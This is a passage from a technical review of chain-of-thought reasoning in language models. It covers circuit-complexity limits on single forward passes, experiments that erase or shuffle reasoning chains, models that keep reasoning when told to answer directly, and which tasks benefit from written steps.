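The probability is over questions drawn at random. The circuits are TC⁰ circuits that may also use random bits. The definition has to fix *d* and *s* in advance, because for any single input length a large enough circuit could store every answer in a table.

A task is serial in their sense if the best accuracy a fixed-depth circuit can reach stays below 100% for long inputs, and maximally serial if such a circuit can do no better than guess. Both properties depend on which questions come up. For example, if nearly every move in the cup game leaves the cups where they are, a circuit can pick out the two or three moves that change anything and combine them, so it gets almost every list of moves right but still fails on some.

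He and colleagues proved three theorems that hold however the model was trained. The first, which they call Necessity, is that erasing the chain brings a model's accuracy down to the ceiling or below it. To erase the chain, an experimenter lets the model finish it, replaces it with text that does not depend on it, such as dots or the question repeated, and makes the model answer. Nothing from the passes that wrote the original chain remains, so the answer depends only on the procedure that made the replacement text, which must itself be shallow, and the one forward pass that follows. Both are circuits of fixed depth, so together they form another circuit of fixed depth, which by definition cannot beat the ceiling. The same holds for any constant number of passes, so the theorem also covers answers of a few tokens and models that loop through their layers a fixed number of times.

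The Depth theorem is about imitating the chain. Suppose a shallow circuit reads the question and writes text that resembles the model's chains. Let η be the average distance between the two, where 0 means that they are equally likely to produce any given text and 1 means that they never produce the same one. Then

model's accuracy − ceiling ≤ η

If a model scores 90% on a task with a ceiling of 10%, every shallow imitation of its chains has a distance of at least 0.8 from the originals. A model therefore could not have written the parts of a good chain for such a task independently of each other.

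According to the third theorem, Locality, a shallow circuit given the question and the finished chain of thought can find the answer at least as often as the model does, because the model itself produces the answer in one forward pass. So a model cannot leave a long serial calculation until it answers.

The theorems follow quickly once a forward pass is treated as a shallow circuit. Finding the highest accuracy such a circuit can reach on a particular task is harder, and for most tasks nobody has done it. The cup game is an exception. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth circuit can do even slightly better than guessing on random lists of moves. The proofbegins by disguising an arbitrary list as a random one. Inserting a random rearrangement and then its reverse after each move leaves the result unchanged, and the moves can then be regrouped so that each looks random. A circuit that beat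 guessing on random lists could therefore be used to solve any list, by running it on many disguised versions, undoing the disguise in each answer, and finding the correct answer from the pattern they form. The whole procedure would fit in a fixed-depth circuit, which the assumption rules out.

### Training small models on the cup game

He and colleagues tested their predictions on small transformers trained from scratch. Each input was a list of rearrangements, one per token, and the model had to name the single rearrangement that results from applying them in order. Mathematicians call this the word problem of a group, which is unrelated to the word problems children solve at school. In the main version, each item in the list was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made by repeatedly cycling three of them, so a random guess is right 1 time in 60, or 1.7%.

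Models that learned to write the running result after every move scored 100% on lists of up to 128 moves. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain of results with filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also needed their chain, scoring 71% to 80% on lists of 32 moves with it and 1.4% to 1.9% without it.

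He and colleagues also trained models that never wrote a chain. To give these models the best chance, they trained them to predict the running result at every position in the list, although the models could not read these predictions back in. Accuracy had collapsed by 16 moves with two layers and by 64 with four, but a model with eight layers was still right 88.6% of the time at 64 moves. On longer lists, the models' predictions were correct at first and then failed after about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The models must have combined several moves per layer, since at one move per layer they would have reached only 2, 4 and 8 moves.

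Doubling the number of layers roughly quadrupled the length a model could handle. Three sizes of small model are too few to predict where a model with 60 layers would fail. The comparison is fair only up to 128 moves, because at 256 even the models with an easier task did badly, having not trained for long enough.

The easier tasks served as controls. One is the clock, with moves of 0 to 59 minutes. Another, written A₄ × Z₅, also has 60 possible results, and the order of the moves matters, but a circuit of fixed depth can still solve it. A third uses all 120 arrangements of five cups. A circuit can rule out half of these by counting the moves that amount to an odd number of swaps, which doubles its chance of guessing correctly. The table gives approximate accuracy in per cent, and its last column is for four-layer models and lists of 128 moves.

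| Task | Guessing | Ceiling | With chain | Chain erased | Trained without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, 60 positions | 1.7 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 100 |
| A₄ × Z₅ | 1.7 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 25 |
| Cups, all 120 arrangements | 0.8 | 1.7 | 100 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Cups, 60 arrangements | 1.7 | 1.7 | 100 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Erasing the chain reduced the models to guessing even on the clock task, where one pass is enough and a model trained without a chain scored 100%. The models trained to write a chain had never learned to solve the task without it. According to the theorem, the drop is unavoidable only on the cups task.

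Li and colleagues had found much the same pattern in 2024. On five-cup rearrangements, shallow models that trained on the intermediate results but could not write them down mostly did no better than chance, while models that wrote them down solved the task. Without a chain of thought, shallow models could still add moderately long lists of numbers modulo 7, where only the remainder after dividing by 7 counts. With a chain, even a single-layer model could do repeated squaring, which means squaring a number again and again and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime.

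### How much the theorems prove

The argument about the cups assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which nobody has proved. He and colleagues, who use a slightly stronger version of this assumption, listed the question as open in September 2026. AI has since settled other long-standing questions in complexity theory. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, mentions proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. That result does not settle whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. If the two classes are the same, He and colleagues' theorems are still true, but the ceiling of the cup game is 100% and the theorems no longer predict a drop.

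A bigger limitation in practice is that these results hold only for sufficiently long inputs, and the theorems do not specify a minimum length. Merrill and Sabharwal warned that transformers might easily solve the same problems on short inputs. The theory therefore does not establish whether one forward pass is enough for a short problem like the one about 17 boxes of pens.

Li and colleagues proved, without any unproved assumption, that one pass is even weaker if the numbers inside a transformer have a fixed number of bits, as they do in real models. Such a transformer cannot determine the parity of long enough strings in one pass. But in He and colleagues' experiments, on strings of 8 to 256 bits, models without a chain of thought got at least 99.7% of parity questions right in 15 of 18 training runs, so these strings were too short to reach the models' limit.

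Failures of large models are also hard to interpret. He and colleagues gave the same tasks to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, framed as a puzzle about an object that can face in 60 named orientations. The prompt listed the rotations and included a table of their effects, and the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. With four rotations, the largest model was right 62% of the time with its chain of thought and 1% when filler tokens replaced it. This matches the predicted collapse, but accuracy fell about as much on the two groups that a shallow circuit can solve, from 60% to 1% on the clock group and from 65% to 3% on A₄ × Z₅.

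He and colleagues report that they wrongly expected almost no drop on these two groups. The models worked through the rotations one at a time in every version. The names of the orientations gave no hint of the shortcut, so to use it the models would have had to discover it from the table.

A shortage of layers probably doesn't explain the failure at four rotations. A specially trained two-layer transformer kept track of about eight moves, and Qwen3-32B has many times more layers, though it may need some of them to look things up in the table. Further evidence comes from a task that required counting the marked items in a text. Replacing Qwen3-32B's chain with filler tokens lowered its accuracy from 99% to 97% on the shortest texts and from 97% to 17% on the longest. Fixed-depth circuits can count, so that drop is not theoretically inevitable, and the model had apparently not learned to count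 that far in one pass.

The same doubt applies to He and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, where we don't know how accurate a model could be in a single forward pass. A large drop in accuracy after erasing the chain of reasoning shows only that the particular model tested needed it.

### When one pass would do but training does not find the way

The clock task can be solved by counting, so a transformer could do it in a single layer. But when He and colleagues trained small models on only lists of moves and final answers, the models did no better than guessing, even with just eight moves. The same kind of model learned the task when training also included the running total at every position. Both had the same number of layers, so the difference came from the information they were given in training.

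Parity was no easier for models trained only on final answers, which reached 66% accuracy on 8-bit strings and 50%, the level of a coin toss, on longer ones. In a related test, He and colleagues trained a model to determine only whether a list of cup moves amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, which is another form of parity. After 120,000 training steps, its accuracy was still no better than chance.

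Parity is hard to learn from answers alone because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, each of which has to reduce the errors a little. But a model that correctly combines 49 of 50 bits is still right only half the time, no better than guessing. If the model instead writes the running parity after each bit, each parity token depends on just two others, the previous parity and the next bit. The model then has only four cases to learn, and all of them come up constantly.

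Amiri and colleagues describe a more general version of this explanation, from work by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, based on a task's sensitivity. Sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For parity, it is *N*, the full length of the input. A transformer can represent a task this sensitive only with finely tuned parameters, where a small change raises the error steeply, and training rarely settles on them when the input is long. With a chain of thought, the parameters need much less precise tuning.

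*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* found that models that answer at once are much better at addition than at multiplication. Sensitivity may also explain this gap. Circuits of fixed depth can do both, but a typical digit of a sum depends mostly on nearby digits, whereas the middle digits of a product depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers. Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits. The models succeeded at every length with a chain of thought but failed to generalise without one, mainly because of the middle digits.

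Short steps help far more if the model also has to learn which bits matter. Suppose the answer is the parity of a hidden selection from 50 bits. There are about 10¹⁵ possible selections, and one that is wrong by a single bit predicts no better than chance. If the training examples also show the running parity after each selected bit, the change from one value to the next equals a single input bit, so the learner has to consider only 50 candidates at a time. Amiri and colleagues cite proofs by Wies and colleagues (2022) and others that intermediate steps in the training data help with such problems, but caution that these proofs do not carry over directly to ordinary parity, where there is no selection to find.

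Training can fail in the same way when the chain leaves out intermediate results. In experiments by He and colleagues on the 60-arrangement cup game, four-layer models trained on chains with every second running result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. Only models trained on the full chain learned the task. A four-layer model trained on every running result could combine about 30 moves in one pass, so a lack of depth cannot explain the failure with every second result. The reason may be the number of cases the model has to learn. A step that applies one move to the previous result has 60 × 60 = 3,600 cases, while a step that applies two has 216,000. For parity, the same change only doubles the number of cases from four to eight, which would fit with Amiri and colleagues' finding that models can skip a step or two on that task.

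The pen problem has the same structure. With two-digit numbers of boxes and pens, there are 8,100 possible multiplications, which appear in training text on all kinds of subjects. If one to nine pens can be broken and two to nine shops can share the rest, there are 583,200 versions of the whole problem. A model that has learned to multiply, subtract and divide can work through any version in writing, even if it has never seen that combination of numbers. Worked solutions that spell out each result give it little practice at doing all three operations in one pass.

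## What happens when reasoning is switched off or cut short

Experimenters take away a model's written steps to make it do all the arithmetic in a problem in one pass. Most methods still leave the model some room to write, and models often use it. Reported losses in accuracy therefore range from zero to more than 80 percentage points, even on similar mathematics problems.

### What each method leaves in place

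| What the experimenter does | What the model can still do |
|---|---|
| Tells the model to give only the answer | Write steps anyway |
| Turns its thinking mode off | Work through the problem in the visible reply |
| Puts an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply | Write a full solution after the block |
| Begins the answer on the model's behalf | Calculate inside the answer, or correct it afterwards |
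| Caps the number of reasoning tokens | Use whatever steps fit under the cap |
| Requires a format that puts the answer first | Explain the answer after giving it |

Turning thinking off in DeepSeek-V4 amounts to inserting an empty reasoning block, as in Qwen3. DeepSeek describes the "Non-think" format as a marker that closes the block immediately, followed by a "summary". Any working therefore goes into the summary.

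*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret words such as "some" and "or", notes that switching reasoning on or off also changes the fixed text around the question. A cap on reasoning tokens changes only how much the model reasons, so it gives a cleaner comparison. But a chain that stops too early may not help. When He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models their puzzle about an object with 60 orientations and capped the chain at various lengths, reasoning helped only when the cap was at least 512 tokens.

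### Models that keep reasoning when told not to

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models actually answer without steps. They tested Qwen3 in three sizes (4, 32 and 235 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. The yes/no questions came from the benchmarks BoolQ and StrategyQA, the multiple-choice questions from MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and the open-ended questions from GSM8K and MATH, the larger set that MATH-500 was drawn from.

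Lei and colleagues tested each model with thinking on and with thinking off. They also tested it with thinking off and one of three added instructions: to think step by step, to write at most a short lead-in, or to "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." In a sixth setting, they began the model's reply with "The answer is" and an opening bracket, and the model continued from there. They ran this setting only on the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash because they could not confirm that the other two models allow it.

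The strictest of their three measures is the share of replies that contain only the answer. For the second, GPT-5.5 checked whether any text before the answer contained at least one real step, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. A restated question or a phrase like "The correct answer is" did not count. Lei and colleagues did not tell GPT-5.5 which model had written the text or whether the answer was right. Five people also labelled a sample of 600 replies, and on average they agreed with GPT-5.5 on 98.8% of them. The third measure scores how closely the text relates to the question, but related text need not contain reasoning, so Lei and colleagues draw their conclusions from the other two.

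With thinking off, the models still wrote visible steps in 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% of those to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of those to open-ended questions (99.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The strict instruction reduced these shares to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. Lei and colleagues call this persistence "thinking inertia".

Scores "without thinking" on open-ended mathematics therefore almost always come from answers that include written steps. On yes/no questions, however, models usually answer directly when thinking is turned off.

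### What the models lose when they comply

On open-ended questions, the strict instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points on average, compared with only turning thinking off. This average covers five models and excludes Gemini-3-Flash, whose lowest setting does not turn reasoning off completely.

Few of the five models had losses near 15 points, because some followed the instruction to give only the answer and others did not. On GSM8K, GPT-5.4 gave only the answer every time and lost 23 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash complied in 87% of its replies and lost 25 points, while Qwen3-32B complied in 93% and lost 49, falling from 93.4% to 44.4%. The smallest and largest Qwen3 models almost never complied, and their accuracy rose by less than a point. The average therefore understates how much accuracy a model loses when it answers these questions directly.

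Writing the start of a model's answer makes it harder for the model to depart from its instructions. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the four models that Lei and colleagues tested this way.

| Setting | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 83.9 | 77.7 | 83.8 |
| Thinking off, strict instruction | 83.9 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| Thinking off, answer begun for the model | 74.7 | 59.9 | 32.8 |

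Beginning the answer lowered accuracy by 9 points more than the strict instruction did on yes/no questions, 13 more on multiple-choice questions and 39 more on open-ended ones. On open-ended questions, accuracy fell most for the two models that had ignored the instruction, from about 80% to 19% for Qwen3-4B and from about 85% to 41% for Qwen3-235B.

Some of these losses come from the method. About a third of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's replies were counted as wrong because the model left the answer space empty, never closed the bracket or put nothing usable inside. This mattered most on yes/no questions, where the three Qwen3 models alone lost only about 4 points. Later corrections also didn't count. Asked whether a crab could stretch out fully on a king-size mattress, Qwen3-235B continued the prepared opening with "yes", compared the sizes and then corrected itself to "no".

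Even this method does not always prevent written steps. On one GSM8K problem, Qwen3-235B wrote "170 + 23 - 20 - 13 = 160" inside the brackets meant for the answer. The measure of visible reasoning did not count this calculation because it was inside the brackets.

### Why yes/no questions seem to lose so little

Part of the explanation is guessing. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share *k* of the questions, and guesses the rest at random from *m* options:

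accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

If removing the steps cuts by 40 points the share of questions a model can answer without guessing, accuracy falls by 40 points on open-ended questions, where guessing almost never works. Lucky guesses reduce the drop to 30 points on questions with four options and 20 points on yes/no questions, even though the loss of ability is the same.

Visible options also let a model rule out wrong answers. One of Lei and colleagues' examples asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide, with a diagonal of 5√5. The options are 2500, 2, 50 and 25. The diagonal is about 11, so 2500 is far too large and 2 is far too small, and a model that can only judge rough sizes can narrow the choice to 25 and 50. Without the options, it has to produce 50 itself. Qwen3-32B followed the strict instruction and gave the right letter when it saw the options, but when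 the same question was open-ended, it wrote out the working despite the instruction.

To separate the form of the answer from the content of the question, Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote each of them in two other forms. The yes/no version proposes an answer and asks whether it is correct, and the open-ended version leaves the options out. These are Qwen3-32B's scores in per cent:

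| Form of the same questions | Thinking off | Thinking off, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78.9 | 69.6 |
| Multiple choice | 77.8 | 52.9 |
| Open-ended | 52.6 | 40.4 |

Removing the options lowered the model's accuracy by 25 points even when it could write out its working. The strict instruction lowered accuracy most on multiple choice, by 25 points, compared with 12 on the open-ended form and 9 on the yes/no form. However, 17% of the model's open-ended replies still contained more than the answer. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost 21 points on the yes/no form, ending at 60.4%, where guessing gives about 50%. The instruction can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on yes/no questions that require calculation.

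The subject makes a large difference even when the question format stays the same. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave only a letter on every MMLU sociology question, but wrote more than a letter on every abstract algebra question. The strict instruction lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 87.6% in sociology and from 92% to 72% in abstract algebra.

The flat yes/no scores in the main experiment have another cause. With thinking off, most models already answered most of these questions directly, so the strict instruction had little reasoning left to remove. Comparing thinking on with thinking off is more informative. Qwen3-32B scored 89% on BoolQ either way, but on StrategyQA, whose questions often require combining several facts, its score fell from 81.5% to 71.3% with thinking off. If half of all guesses are right, a 10-point drop means the model was guessing on about one in five questions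 that it could work out with thinking on.

When reasoning is switched off or cut short, large losses of accuracy on open-ended mathematics occur mainly because the questions require calculation. The open-ended format makes the loss fully visible, since the model cannot guess or choose an answer from a list.

### Thinking on and off in the same model

Developers and researchers often publish scores for the same model with thinking on and off. The table combines results, in per cent, from *DeepSeek-V4*, *Path-Lock Expert* and *HRBench*. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

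| Model | Benchmark | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | HMMT, February 2026 | 95.2 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | LiveCodeBench | 93.5 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 87.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 61.7 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 92.0 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MATH-500 | 85.0 | 86.8 |

The gaps are widest on competition mathematics, and they would probably be wider if the models had answered directly with thinking off. Qwen3.5-9B wrote an average of 12,800 tokens per AIME problem with thinking off, more than the average of about 11,600 that Qwen3-4B wrote with thinking on. The two columns therefore often compare a long chain of reasoning with a shorter one.

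In DeepSeek's tests with thinking off, the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 40.8% on HMMT, nine points more than the larger V4-Pro. The two were almost level with thinking at its maximum, at 94.8% for Flash and 95.2% for Pro. Flash may have done better with thinking off because it wrote more working in its replies, although *DeepSeek-V4* does not give their lengths.

Most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain from reasoning comes from turning it on rather than from making it longer. On HMMT, the model scored 94.0% on the middle setting, "Think High", 1.2 points below its score on the highest setting. The extra length mattered more on Apex, a set of much harder problems, where the model scored 0.4% with thinking off, 27.4% on the middle setting and 38.3% on the highest.

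If the length limit is too tight, reasoning can appear to lower accuracy. In Lei and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B scored 59.1% on MATH with thinking on and 72.3% with thinking off. With thinking on, its whole reply was limited to 4,096 tokens, and many chains of reasoning probably hit that limit before they reached an answer.

### Skipping the reasoning block but keeping the solution

Ma, He and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* that a reasoning model could do as well without its reasoning block as with it when both used the same number of tokens. Their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, normally writes a long exploratory chain, then a step-by-step solution, and finally the answer. The researchers filled in the reasoning block with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking.", and the model went straight to the solution.

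The model still wrote out the solution step by step. On the pen problem, this method would remove any false starts and double-checking, but the model could still write 408 and 399 before 133.

When the researchers set no limit on length, the model did equally well with and without the reasoning block on two formal-proof benchmarks, and used less than a third as many tokens without it. On the other five benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics and programming, the model was less accurate without the block when it had only one attempt per problem.

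The results changed when both versions were limited to about 700 tokens per problem. On AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without the reasoning block and 28.9% with it. If the model was still reasoning when the tokens ran out, the software closed the block and prompted the model for an answer, so it never reached its solution. Without the block, it could spend all 700 tokens on the solution. The test therefore compares a short solution with the start of a long exploration. At around 3,500 tokens, reasoning was again ahead on a single attempt.

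The rest of the advantage comes from making several attempts. Ma and colleagues used a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts were correct, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. For a problem that the model gets right in 4 of 16 attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 73%. On this measure, skipping the block caught up with full reasoning as *k* grew, and with equal budgets it moved ahead from two attempts on most of the benchmarks.

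A user, however, has to know which of the attempts is right. This is easy for formal proofs, because a program called Lean checks each one. On these proofs, several attempts without the reasoning block matched the accuracy of full reasoning with a quarter of the tokens, and produced an answer about seven times faster because they ran in parallel. Ordinary mathematics problems have no such checker. On AIME 2025, with 3,500 tokens per attempt, pass@*k* was 53.7% without the block and 40.0% with it. When Ma and colleagues took the most common answer instead, the scores were 33.3% and 30.0%, a difference of one question in 30.

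Skipping the reasoning block worked least well on programming problems, where it barely shortened the replies. The model had apparently moved much of its reasoning into the solution.

Ma and colleagues showed that a reasoning model can often do without long exploration, especially if it can try several times and check the results. Their method kept the written steps, so it did not test whether the model needs them.

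### Erasing, cutting and shuffling a finished chain

He and colleagues, who proved the theorems about the ceiling of a task, removed the solution too. They tested three smaller models from the family that Ma and colleagues used, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, along with Qwen3-32B. After a model finished its chain, they erased or altered the chain and wrote the start of the final answer themselves. The model then had at most 64 tokens to complete the answer and could not reopen its reasoning block.

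On MATH-500, replacing the reasoning chain with filler tokens lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, the only model tested on AIME, lost 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 problems. Scores were within 11 points of each other whether the chain was replaced with filler, an empty block, random tokens or the question repeated over and over, so confusion from reading thousands of filler tokens was not the main cause of the drop.

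Without their chains of thought, the models still solved 13% to 33% of the MATH-500 problems, and the largest model solved the most. Removing the chain lowered accuracy by about the same amount at every model size, because larger models solved more problems directly but also solved more of the hard ones with a chain.

He and colleagues also kept only the first part of each reasoning chain and then required the model to answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024.

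| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy (%) | Correct answer already written in that part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| First half | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| First three quarters | 60.0 | 68.3 |

The two columns rise together, which suggests that the model could seldom give the answer unless it had already written it in its working. But the percentages are totals over all the problems, so they don't prove that the model succeeded on exactly those problems where the answer had appeared.

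Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The order of the steps could still matter during reasoning, because the model had already worked through them in the right order before the shuffle. Afterward, it only had to find the sentence that stated the result. If a chain for the pen problem ends with "each shop gets 133", the model can read that sentence just as easily in the middle of the chain.

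Shuffling the individual tokens in the chain harmed accuracy as much as erasing the chain. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to zero on AIME and to 33% on MATH-500, even though 33% to 45% of the shuffled MATH-500 chains still contained the correct answer. A short answer such as 5 stays intact when the tokens are shuffled, but the surrounding text no longer identifies it as the answer.

A drop in accuracy after shuffling is weaker evidence than a drop after erasing, as He and colleagues point out. They built two transformers that write identical chains for the cup game. After a shuffle, one still answers every question correctly because it picks the most frequent token. The other works only with chains in the proper order, so it is reduced to guessing. So whether accuracy drops depends on how a model reads its chain, and it can drop even when the chain still contains everything the model needs.

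Further reinforcement learning did not change the overall pattern. He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers in some runs and giving random rewards in others. Erasing the chain still caused a large drop in accuracy in 19 of the 22 versions they tested. Shuffling its sentences usually did little harm, although one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 78% to 69%. The other three versions scored the same no matter what replaced their chain, and two of them had almost stopped solving problems.

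These tests are consistent with Ma and colleagues' results because they differ in what the model could write after the empty reasoning block. When it can still write a full solution, it loses little or no accuracy on many problems, but when it must answer immediately, it loses more than half of its accuracy on MATH-500 and nearly all of it on AIME.

### Formats that put the answer first

Software that uses language models often requires replies in a fixed format, which can accidentally suppress reasoning if the answer field comes first. One prompt in *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) deliberately requires the reply to open with "Answer:" and the number, and allows reasoning only below that. By then the reasoning is too late to help, as it was for LaMDA in Wei and colleagues' tests. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a prompt designed to produce structured reasoning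 stopped working when other instructions asked for the conclusion first.

Requiring a particular output format can also eliminate written reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older model without a reasoning block, on hard competition problems. The model scored 60% when it could reason freely and 51% when its reply only had to be valid JSON, a common data format. Adding a long specification of the JSON fields lowered the score to 34%. The model scored 10% when it had to submit its answer as a function call, which supplies values for another program to use. In practice, it wrote only those values, so it had no written steps to build on.

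The simplest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the answer, as the templates in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) did. A format like this can even improve on free text. *The Format Tax* (2026) gave models logic puzzles about working out who owns what from a list of clues. In free text, 16% of Olmo 3.1 32B's replies were guesses without any reasoning, and a required reasoning field prevented this. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 4 to 13 points from structured formats. In free text, they tended to start by filling in a table before they had worked through the clues, which committed them to early mistakes.

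Answering before reasoning can improve accuracy on some tasks. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), models had to pick the correct statement about a picture from several candidates. A model with 7 billion parameters got 9.2% of 500 questions wrong when it reasoned first and 5.0% when it answered first. Answering first corrected 29 answers and made eight wrong. According to the paper, a model that reasons first may write about a wrong statement and then be influenced by its own text. The task depends on recognising what is in the picture, so there are few intermediate results to write down.

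## Questions on which steps help little, or do harm

Written steps help little on many tasks, such as picking the right statement about a picture. The broadest survey of such tasks is *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2025) by Sprague and colleagues. They gathered results from over 100 papers that compared answers with and without a chain of thought, then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models.

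In the published results, writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as joining the last letters of words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, and moderately on logic puzzles and murder mysteries. It helped little or not at all on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. Across 13 datasets of knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, only 59 of the 182 pairings of a model with a dataset showed a statistically significant improvement, and 26 of those were on MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

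### The equals sign

MMLU covers law and sociology as well as algebra, so Sprague and colleagues examined which of its questions accounted for the gain in accuracy from step-by-step reasoning. They split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. When neither contained one, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers with steps. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain.

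The equals sign is a rough marker of calculation. It often appears only in the response, after the model has written out its steps, so people can't use it to decide in advance whether to ask for them.

To find out why calculation matters so much, the researchers separated planning a solution from carrying it out. The model first wrote a plan as a short computer program. For the problem about the 17 boxes of pens, the plan might be:

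working = 17 × 24 − 9

each = working ÷ 3

The model then either gave the program's result immediately or worked through the program in writing. In a third version, ordinary software ran the program. For logic problems, the plan was a set of formal statements, and the software was a theorem prover.

On many datasets, models got most of the gain from a chain of thought only when they wrote out the execution as well as the plan, especially on mathematics. In most cases, accuracy was higher still when software carried out the whole plan. Wei and colleagues had found that a calculator barely helped PaLM, but their calculator only redid the sums in a chain that the model had already written. One of the test sets here also had larger numbers than GSM8K.

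This explains why a chain of thought helps so little with common-sense questions. A model can write a paragraph about milk before answering whether a person would keep it in a fridge or a bookcase, but the question has no intermediate results to keep track of.

The 14 models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model. Later tests mostly find the same split between questions where steps help and questions where they don't. On OptimalThinkingBench, a 2025 benchmark that *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises, thinking brings little or no benefit on simple questions from 72 domains, but it does help with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) tested models that read both images and text, and found no systematic gain in literature, history, art, music, sociology or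 psychology.

### Exam questions that mix facts with inference

The 2024 view needs the most correction on hard science questions. The table gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, in per cent, from *DeepSeek-V4*. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many academic fields, and SimpleQA-Verified consists of questions about single, obscure facts.

| Benchmark | Thinking off | Think High | Think Max |
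|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

The gain is under five points on MMLU-Pro but 17 points on GPQA Diamond, where the middle setting already achieves nearly all of it. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows the same pattern, rising from 83.0% to 86.2% on MMLU-Pro and from 71.2% to 88.1% on GPQA Diamond. The gains would probably be larger if measured against true direct answers.

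GPQA questions in physics and chemistry often require the model to recall a law and then apply it over several steps, so a gain on GPQA is compatible with what Sprague and colleagues found. DeepSeek does not split its scores by subject or by whether a question needs calculation, so these figures cannot show how much of the gain comes from recalling facts and how much from working through the steps.

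Little room for improvement remains on GPQA Diamond. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, Claude Opus 5 scores 93.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.1%.

### Recalling a single fact

Reasoning helps models even with questions that involve no calculation, such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" It is hard to see what writing out steps could add, since training either stored the answer in the model's parameters or did not.

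Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. They drew up to 100 answers to each question from SimpleQA-Verified and the template-based EntityQuestions. Thinking raised pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, for every model on both question sets, and the weaker models gained most. It nearly doubled pass@*k* at high *k* for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. So reasoning brought out facts that the model must have stored but seldom produced in dozens of direct attempts.

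The gain did not come from splitting complicated questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and reasoning did not clearly help more on the rest, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

One possible explanation is that the model simply gets more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt, in per cent.

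| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None (thinking off) | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

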